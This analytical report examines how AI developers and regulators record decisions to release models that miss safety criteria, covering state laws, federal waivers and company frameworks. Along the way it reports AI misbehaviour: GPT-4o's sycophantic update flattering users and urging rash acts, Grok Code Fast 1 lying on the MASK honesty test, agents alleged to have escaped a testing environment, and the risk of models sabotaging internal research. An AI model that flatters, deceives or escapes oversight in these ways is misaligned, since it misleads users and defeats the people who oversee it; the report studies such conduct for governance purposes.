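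The ban on misleading statements may force some disclosure anyway. A report that described nine passed tests and omitted a failed tenth would arguably mislead readers, even if every sentence were true. A report that described the testing only in general terms and made no claim about compliance might not, and the attorney general would have to argue about what readers would infer from it. On the law's text alone, a developer that knowingly departs from its framework can't lie about doing so, but it may be able to disclose very little.

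Employees could reveal a departure that the company had left out. The law protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the attorney general about what they reasonably believe is a violation by their employer. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the employee who made the report monthly, and share the disclosures and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They needn't share them with an officer or director whom the employee accuses.

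This channel can produce a dated record of what the leadership knew. If the tester who saw the 7 in 100 reported through it in March, the officers and directors should have received the disclosure within about three months. They could not later call the continued use of the model an oversight. But the late amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester would be in a weaker position.

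The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

A recent lawsuit shows how little evidence the state may have of a company's internal decisions. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, citing state law on unfair competition and nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their testing environment, which leaves open whether OpenAI noticed them. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.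 If so, the state was trying to reconstruct internal decisions from messages sent to outsiders.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that replaced its main text with one much closer to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the signing of the amendments to 27 March 2026. Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers in Illinois have until 2028 to meet the framework and audit duties.

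| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

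MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that earlier drafts of the RAISE Act included outside audits and whistleblower protections, which the final version dropped. New York's law adds a regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services. The amended act gives the department broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use those powers to ask for more detail about release decisions than the statute does, but only within the law's purposes.

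Illinois will be the first state to require an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days and send it to the state.

An auditor who compared the hypothetical company's framework with its test results should notice that the result of 7 exceeds the limit of 5. The auditor would then ask whether anyone had granted an exception and whether the framework allowed it, and a company without a decision record would struggle to answer. However, the audit only checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a developer with lenient criteria could pass every year.

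California also considered requiring annual audits, which an earlier version of SB 53 would have introduced from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The enacted law does not require them. The state has since signed two related laws, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). One sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors.

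The same announcement recommends that California, rather than each company, set baseline safety standards, and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment. These proposals are not law. If legislators adopted them, a company whose model missed a baseline could no longer pass by rewriting its own policy. It would need either a better model or the state's permission.

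### Bills before Congress

Congress has three main proposals for regulating the most capable models, none of which is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news outlet Transformer, describes the three proposals as they stood in early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. They would be binding, unlike the voluntary White House accord that AI companies signed in September.

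The FRONTIER Act would change release decisions least. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarises the bill's July version, which included risk-management frameworks, model cards and independent audits. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would still write many of the criteria they have to meet.

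The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. If the company had disclosed a missed criterion, the approval could show that the government had accepted it too, but not whether the company's own managers had understood the result.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might see a test report arrive and hear staff discuss it, which would give an investigator evidence from outside the company's files. How useful that evidence is would depend on whether the evaluators kept their own notes and attended the meetings where managers made release decisions.

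### Waivers at federal agencies

The federal government already has a system of published waivers for its own use of AI, under a memo called M-25-21 that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) reproduces the memo. It replaced a Biden-era memo, and the Federation of American Scientists still treated it as the current guidance in 2026. M-25-21 applies to agencies, not to the companies that supply them.

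M-25-21 sets minimum practices for *high-impact* AI, meaning systems whose use has significant consequences for people. Agencies must test these systems before using them, monitor them afterwards, arrange human supervision and let people appeal decisions. They had 365 days, until April 2026, to document compliance. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* notes that an agency must stop or pause any high-impact use that does not comply.

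An agency's chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice for a particular use through a written determination. The agency must track its waivers, report them to the budget office and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Hunton adds that the agency must publish a justification with each waiver.

Suppose an agency uses AI to sort disability claims, and the supplier replaces the model a week before a surge in applications. Testing the new version would take a month. The chief AI officer could waive the testing requirement, explain that pausing the system would delay payments, and have staff review every claim that the model marks for rejection. The public could then read which requirement the agency waived, who had the authority to waive it and why. If the agency dated and signed the waiver before the new model went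 into use, no one would need a subpoena or a whistleblower to establish that the agency had authorised its use without the required testing.

If the agency used the untested model without a waiver, it would have broken the rule. The missing waiver would also indicate, at least on paper, that nobody with the authority to approve the model's use had done so. An investigator would still have to find out whether somebody had knowingly gone ahead without authority or nobody had noticed that the model was new.

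The number of waivers an agency publishes is a poor measure of how safe its AI systems are. An agency that publishes none may have met every requirement, missed its own failures, or stopped using the systems that fell short. If it publishes ten, it may be careless, or it may be unusually good at finding and admitting problems. The justifications are more informative, especially if they include the compensating measure and the waiver's end date.

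The chief AI officer works for the agency that wants to use the system, so this arrangement has the same weakness as letting an AI company approve its own exceptions. Publication helps because outsiders can criticise a poor reason, but nobody independent has to agree to the waiver first. The officer may also feel pressure to waive any requirements the system fails to meet if the risks are assessed after the contract is signed. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and suppliers had trouble working out when in a purchase to assess the risks.

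The waivers also apply to practices, most of which are steps an agency must take rather than scores a system must reach. If an agency tested its claims software and found that it wrongly rejected 1 applicant in 10, the agency would have carried out the required test. It might decide that this error rate was tolerable and use the software without a waiver. An AI developer that borrowed the federal model would have to extend it to cover failed tests as well as missing ones.

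## How AI companies' safety frameworks allow exceptions

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's safety framework has a procedure called a waiver, but either company could still release a model that missed one of its framework's criteria. It could accept the risk as the rule allows, override the rule or change it.

The hypothetical model gave 7 dangerous answers per 100 when the limit was 5. If the framework let the head of safety consider account screening, approving the launch would be an acceptance under the rule. If the framework didn't allow this and the chief executive launched the model anyway, that would be an override. If the company raised the limit to 8 the day before launch, that would be a rule change, and the model would pass.

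Acceptances, overrides and policy changes would also leave different records. After an acceptance, the files should contain someone's reasons. An override breaches the policy, so the people responsible may prefer not to record it. After a policy change, the release complies with the new version, so an investigator who reads only that version will find nothing wrong.

### Anthropic's move from fixed safeguards to a judgement about risk

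Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required specific safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic described the 2024 version as keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". A model that reached a capability level without the required safeguards clearly missed a release criterion.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, lists what Anthropic plans to do about each dangerous capability and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 tier, which includes security controls and filters against dangerous requests. The policy recommends that developers across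 the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it, and it declines to commit to the industry recommendations as a whole unless others follow them too.

This leaves fewer criteria for a system to miss. If the limit of 5 in 100 were part of an industry recommendation, Anthropic would discuss a result of 7 in a report and could launch the system without an exception.

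The discussion appears in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. The company collects criticism from other staff, and usually from trusted outsiders, and sends it with the draft to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to allow any development or release that depends on it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. At least 200 employees receive the full report. The public gets a redacted version, and Anthropic must disclose each redaction.

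For each threat, the report covers the risk that remains after safeguards and whether Anthropic's models have crossed the relevant capability threshold. It ends with a *risk-benefit determination*, in which the company explains why it does or doesn't believe the benefits justify the risks. The report is closer than the EU's Model Report to the release record proposed earlier. It identifies who decides, and sending the criticism to the board preserves some dissent.

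A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models on a given date, not one launch. If Anthropic publishes a report on 1 March and releases an upgraded model on 10 March, the next report might not appear until 1 September. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis at launch only if it judges the new model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a modest upgrade, an investigator would have to rely on the system card and whatever the Responsible Scaling Officer wrote down when approving the release. The policy makes the officer responsible for approving releases but doesn't require a written record of each approval.

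### Deviations, internal use and complaints

Once Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or report any noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones, generally in the next report. The company must also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

If a filter described in the March report stopped working for ten days in April, the September report should mention the gap and what it meant for the overall level of risk. An engineer might have switched the filter off to fix a fault, with a manager's approval, or it might have failed without anyone noticing. Both are deviations, but the policy does not require Anthropic to explain which happened. Anthropic could tell the public by adding one sentence to the report.

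Anthropic must also review, after the fact, some decisions to use models internally. The requirement covers decisions made between Risk Reports about models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either because they might act against the company's intentions or because they can automate research. The next report must discuss how the company made each decision and whether it still looks reasonable given what has been learned since. This requirement is valuable, but it would be more valuable if the policy also required a note written on the day of each decision, which hindsight couldn't affect.

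Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The company must investigate promptly, document the report and the findings, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it found unjustified. If a justified report involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly, and it may also tell the public.

In the hypothetical release, a tester who knew about the 7 in 100 could use this channel, and the investigation would then record who else had known. The Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the people who may receive reports, but also approves releases and interprets the policy, so a complaint about an approval could go to the person who gave it. Anthropic therefore lets staff report to an executive outside the officer's line of management, and at least one board member must receive any report about the officer's conduct.

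### The marginal risk argument

Anthropic gave up its earlier, unconditional commitments because of what it calls a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to build safeguards and the others carried on without any, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

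The policy now allows the marginal risk argument, the argument that a release adds little danger because other developers' models already pose the same danger. This is sometimes sound. For example, if three rivals already sell models that will explain how to make a nerve agent, withholding a fourth such model protects few people.

Every developer can use the same argument, so small increases in risk can add up. Suppose existing models create a 2% chance of a mass-casualty attack each year, and each new release adds 0.1 percentage points. Ten companies could each release a model and describe the added risk as small, but together they would raise the chance to 3%. Each company after the first would have compared its model with a baseline that earlier releases had raised, much as each of Mulloy's shuttle waivers looked reasonable beside the one before. Comparing risks on launch day also leaves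 out any influence a company might have on governments, customers and rivals by refusing to release a model.

Even if Anthropic is right about the incentives, it could have kept the old criteria and required a published exception, approved by the board, whenever a rival's conduct made compliance pointless. Readers could then have counted the exceptions and compared each one with the original rule.

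The current policy keeps part of that discipline. Anthropic must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. If the company judges that AI systems like its own are creating a high risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the Risk Report must cover four more subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
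- how much that comparison affected its assessment;
- the benefits of keeping or advancing its models;
- what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

When the argument plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must each explicitly approve it.

This resembles the US defence rule that a higher risk needs a more senior signature, except that the trigger is a type of argument instead of a level of danger. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. If the two executives considered its role minor, they could approve the report themselves. The board and the trust would still receive the report, but they could object only after the decision.

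Anthropic has also made some promises that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay its model until it can do so. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. A record of a release would need to include what Anthropic believed about its competitors at the time. Otherwise a later reader couldn't tell whether it had decided it had no duty to delay or had never considered the question.

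### OpenAI's advisers and decision-makers

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy on risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice.

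Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test a model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has reached the High capability threshold or the more dangerous Critical one. A model at the High level in biology, for example, could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A second report describes the safeguards, the evidence that they work and the residual risk. The group can then recommend release, request more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release.

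The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, and the framework expressly lists "accepting any residual risks" among that person's responsibilities. The decision-maker may reject the group's advice or decide without its participation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

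OpenAI clearly identifies its accepting authority, which the EU Code doesn't require. But a reader may struggle to tell an acceptance from an override. Suppose the Safety Advisory Group finds that users can get round a model's filter too easily, and the chief executive approves the launch. This is an acceptance under the rule if the chief executive believes the group is wrong and the filter is good enough, but an override if the chief executive agrees that the filter is inadequate and wants to launch before a competitor, because the framework forbids release without sufficient safeguards. The test results, the group's advice and the launch date would be the same in both cases.

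OpenAI promises to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning, but makes no similar promise about the chief executive's reasons for rejecting the group's advice. For major releases, the company promises to publish its reasoning for deploying, but it need not reveal that the group recommended something else. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, so they might learn that the company had launched against the group's advice even when the public could not.

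In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. If the residual risk is above an acceptable level, the company will not deploy the model without further safeguards. These commitments closely follow the Code of Practice and, like the Code, include no provision for recording a decision to deploy a model despite an unacceptable risk.

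The legal consequences of an override may also depend on which document it breaches. SB 53 binds OpenAI to its Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Departing from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy could therefore break a public promise without breaking California law, unless the legal document contained the same rule. The two OpenAI documents are not always easy to separate, because the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a deployment.

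OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could also complicate an investigation in Europe. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU Code, and its board supervises the risks there, but the framework leaves the decision to release a model with OpenAI's chief executive or a designate. An EU official who asked the Irish directors why OpenAI had accepted a risk might learn only what someone in California had told the directors.

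### Weaker safeguards after a rival's release

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to an exception is a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this. It must also judge that the reduction won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than that developer's, and share information to support that claim.

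Suppose OpenAI requires a filter to block 95% of dangerous biology requests, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose filter blocks 60%. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 80% if it met the other conditions. The public would know that the requirement had changed and by how much, which is more than they would learn if OpenAI quietly released a model that blocked 80%.

The clause has no expiry date. If the rival improved its filter to 97% the following month, the reason for the lower requirement would be gone, but the clause would not oblige OpenAI to restore the original 95%. OpenAI would still have to stay ahead of the rival if the clause's conditions continue to apply after the change, which the wording leaves unclear. A review date, like those in the New Zealand security manual, would remove the doubt.

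OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The group could decide that a filter blocking 80% of requests is sufficient partly because people can already get the same help elsewhere. That would be a marginal risk argument, but OpenAI would not have lowered a requirement, so it would arguably not have to make a public acknowledgement. Anthropic's rule is better on this point because it applies whenever a marginal risk argument plays a major role, whether or not the company changes a requirement.

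### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and split its work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report, and both sides agree that senior staff now lead the separate areas.

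Assigning each subject to a separate team doesn't formally change who may accept a risk, because the Preparedness Framework gives that power to the company's leadership and an advisory role to the Safety Advisory Group. But it may affect what they know when they decide. A single team covering every subject might notice that a model's skill at hacking could help it defeat the monitoring that the biology safeguards rely on. Separate teams can notice this too, but only if somebody puts their findings together. Otherwise they could miss it, even if each team does its own work well.

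The change also makes it harder to tell who holds a role. The Frontier Governance Framework lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, but OpenAI's reply to the report didn't mention anyone with that title. A decision record should give the person's name as well as their job title, because a title alone can become difficult to interpret after a reorganisation.

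### Astra and the duty to halt development

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the strictest rule in its Preparedness Framework for the first time. When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. When OpenAI published the framework in 2025, it had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

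OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an upcoming model. Public records of when a developer learned of a problem are rarely this precise. The company paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security controls and let other work continue.

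On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the largest planned training run was on hold while smaller-scale training went ahead. The company also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. Ten days later, it restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

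OpenAI could have followed its rule in at least two ways. The stricter controls it introduced in early August may have been the Critical standard, so work that met them could continue. Or the duty to halt may have begun only when the company confirmed the rating, by which time it had adopted the new requirements. But if the duty began on 7 August and OpenAI had not yet specified the standard, continuing the smaller training runs was an override. The Frontier Governance Framework somewhat supports the earlier date, because it describes the company treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

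A dated entry would show which account is right if it set out the Critical standard, when OpenAI adopted it and who approved it. The September announcement describes the safeguards in detail but doesn't identify an approver or mention a revised framework.

It can be hard to establish that a model has missed a vague criterion. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring should stop some of the requests that the model doesn't refuse. But OpenAI's framework gives no figure for "sufficiently minimize", so readers can't tell whether 91.5% was high enough, or whether the company had chosen a required level before it saw the result.

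### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind relies more on a formal argument for safety. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 2026, is built around critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. This version introduced lower, tracked levels. According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches one of these lower levels triggers a proportionate assessment and safeguards before the risk becomes critical.

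Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, before the company deploys a model broadly, a designated internal body must review and approve a documented safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough.

An approved safety case would help an investigator because it records the decision together with the argument for it. In the hypothetical release, a reader could check whether the approved argument included the 7 in 100. If it gave the previous model's 4 in 100 instead, the approval would be genuine, but the missed criterion would still be an oversight. If it included the 7 in 100 and explained why account screening was enough, it would show that the body had accepted the miss. The safety case might not record disagreement among the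 body's members, though, since its purpose is to argue for one conclusion.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is at the other extreme. Its 2025 framework contains the clause quoted earlier, which lets a release's expected benefits outweigh a failed benchmark. Anthropic also weighs benefits against risks, but it has to explain the result in a published report, and its policy identifies who must approve that report. Under xAI's clause, a manager who released the model that scored 7 in 100 could cite the clause a year later and would be hard to contradict. Neither Anthropic's policy nor xAI's clause requires the company to try further safeguards first, as medical device manufacturers must.

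### Changing the rule before a release

A company that can't meet a criterion and doesn't want to record an exception can amend the criterion instead. The companies differ in who must approve an amendment and how soon the public learns of it.

| Framework | Who decides on a change | When the company publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | On or before the day it takes effect |
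| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The company's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | No stated deadline |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The legal department runs the process; a board committee and the Irish board review material changes | Within 30 days |

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can together approve an ordinary acceptance of risk, but changing the safety policy requires higher approval. This gives the two executives a modest incentive to accept a risk openly instead of rewriting the policy. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the same leadership makes both kinds of decision.

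Readers may learn little even from a published change to a safety framework, as Anthropic's amendment of 14 May 2025 shows. At the time, Anthropic's policy required a set of protections called the ASL-3 Security Standard for models above certain capability thresholds. The standard was meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run a copy without any filters. It already did not have to protect against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The amendment extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under ASL-3 protections.

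Anthropic (2026) was open about the change itself, describing it in the version history as "a minor revision" to a footnote and linking to a marked-up copy of the policy. In the changelog, Anthropic explains that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. That was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any request, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so Anthropic thought they did not significantly affect the risk. For the threat from automated AI research, the concern was generally that the model itself might sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

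This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single employee who stole the weights and posted them online could also give many people an unprotected model, and Anthropic couldn't recall the copies. The company may have thought this too unlikely to matter.

The changelog leaves out whether Anthropic's security met the old wording on 14 May. If it did, the amendment only corrected a standard that was stricter than the threat required. If it didn't, and executives knew that, then Anthropic accepted a gap in its protection against insiders by changing the rule, so Claude Opus 4 needed no exception. If nobody had checked, the change might have hidden an oversight. The published reasons are consistent with all three possibilities. A company that changes a criterion shortly before a release could remove this ambiguity by reporting how the model and its safeguards compare with both the old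 wording and the new.

Some amendments also affect other protections. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified when it would consider AI research automated enough to cross its threshold. One test is whether AI is dramatically accelerating progress. AI tools might greatly speed up research while other obstacles, such as the difficulty of finding new ideas, slow it down by the same amount. Progress would then continue at its usual pace, even though it would have been far slower without the tools. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue.

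The decision may be sensible, and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define. But Anthropic must have outsiders review a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses this threshold and contains significant redactions, so a narrower definition could postpone the first compulsory review. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review at any time, which reduces the problem.

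Interpreting a rule usually leaves less evidence than amending it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and the policy requires neither board approval nor a changelog entry for them. In May 2025, the company amended the policy so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and outsiders at least know the date and the stated reasons. It could perhaps have reached a similar result by deciding that the standard had never been meant to cover these insiders. Anthropic could also log its interpretations, with the date of each and the test results the officer had already seen.

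## What the records of actual AI releases show

Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google have each released or tested a model in a way that broke, or may have broken, one of their own safety rules. For each case, an outsider can ask what the rule was, what happened, who knew, who made the decision, and whether the company wrote its explanations at the time or afterwards. The companies' documents usually cover the rule and what happened, but they seldom name who made the decision or show when the reasons for it were written. As a result, a reader often can't tell whether the company knowingly accepted a risk or overlooked it.

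### Anthropic's review of its own compliance

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and reviewed how well it had followed the old one. It listed four departures from the policy's rules for testing and judged that each posed minimal risk. None involved a model that had failed a safety test.

Anthropic finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It said the delay let its teams improve their *elicitation*, the methods testers use to draw out a model's best performance. This explanation leaves unclear whether anyone decided to delay. A manager may have given the testers three more days to improve elicitation, or the testers may have overrun and used the extra time for it. Anthropic also called the policy's definition of the interval ambiguous, so its staff may have thought they were on time.

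Anthropic had also changed the tasks it used to test how well a model could work on its own. The policy specified placeholder tasks, and Anthropic believed its replacements were a stronger test. On one reading, the policy required Anthropic to amend the policy's text as well. The review doesn't show whether anyone noticed this at the time, so any breach may have been an oversight, even though the change of tasks was deliberate.

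Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look less dangerous than it is. This is the only shortfall for which Anthropic cited an internal document, a Capability Report that disclosed the missing techniques. Someone therefore knew about them by the time staff wrote the report. If executives read it before relying on the tests, they accepted the gap. The omission itself looks more like a lapse than a decision, because Anthropic added that it was "now systematically tracking these gaps".

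The old policy also mentioned a sixfold *scaling buffer*, a margin meant to give warning before a larger model became dangerous. Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin. It explained that its techniques couldn't make such predictions with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. This reads most like a choice, because the company gives a reason for using a substitute. But staff could have thought of that reason during the review rather than when they designed the tests.

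Three of the four remedies changed the policy. Anthropic extended the testing interval to six months, clarified the rule about changing tasks and added a note about the buffer. These changes may all be sensible, and a three-day delay hardly matters. But a longer deadline helps only if the old one was too short, and staff who forgot a three-month deadline could forget a six-month one too. Anthropic seems to have seen both problems, since it concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. It deserves credit for publishing the list, because outsiders would probably never have noticed the delay.

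### OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch process had no test for it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers'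 impressions, then launched it because users had reacted well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but the company had not made avoiding it a condition of launch. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. The update therefore missed no release criterion that OpenAI has described.

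This is why the case falls between an accepted risk and an oversight. The decision-makers chose to launch despite a warning, but they didn't know what the warning was about. They accepted the risk that something was slightly wrong with the model's manner, and overlooked the risk that it would encourage people in distress to act rashly. OpenAI could therefore truthfully write both that it "didn't catch this before launch" and that it decided to launch despite the testers' doubts.

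A criterion would have made the warning harder to dismiss. Suppose OpenAI had required that the update endorse a user's mistaken belief in at most 5 of 100 test conversations, and the update had done so in 12. Releasing it would then have required someone to approve an exception, unless nobody noticed the result. Without a criterion, the testers had only a feeling to weigh against favourable numbers, much as some Starliner staff thought they had to prove the capsule unsafe.

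OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. That should help, as long as someone writes the judgement down. The account from May summarises the testers' views without quoting them, and it was written after the outcome of the launch was known. If a tester had written "it agrees with everything I say" before the launch, the decision would look much more like an acceptance.

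### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025 that required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" before deployment. MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model lies under pressure. Testers first put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie and record its response. They then ask separately what it believes, and count a lie if its beliefs are consistent and its response contradicts them.

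Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, almost 22 points above the limit and far too much for sampling error to explain. xAI suggested that the rate might be partly due to its safety training, which taught the model to answer any query that didn't show a clear intent to do something prohibited. The company added that the model was intended for coding and that it didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns".

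Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account from the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes xAI as arguing that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but the model card only gives a reason for not worrying about the score and never mentions the limit. The framework has no exemption for coding models, and xAI acknowledges in the card that people could use this one for general chat, which is why it ran the same honesty test as on its main model. Gallagher also argues that the risk of losing control may be greater for models that act on their own, and a coding agent that falsely reports a successful test could cause trouble.

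xAI might have relied on the framework's clause letting benefits outweigh a benchmark for some types of release, but the card doesn't mention that either. The company clearly knew the score. It had published the limit less than a week before, so the people who approved the release probably knew the rule too. The likeliest explanation is that someone accepted the miss, but the public documents don't identify that person or show whether they thought they were granting an exception.

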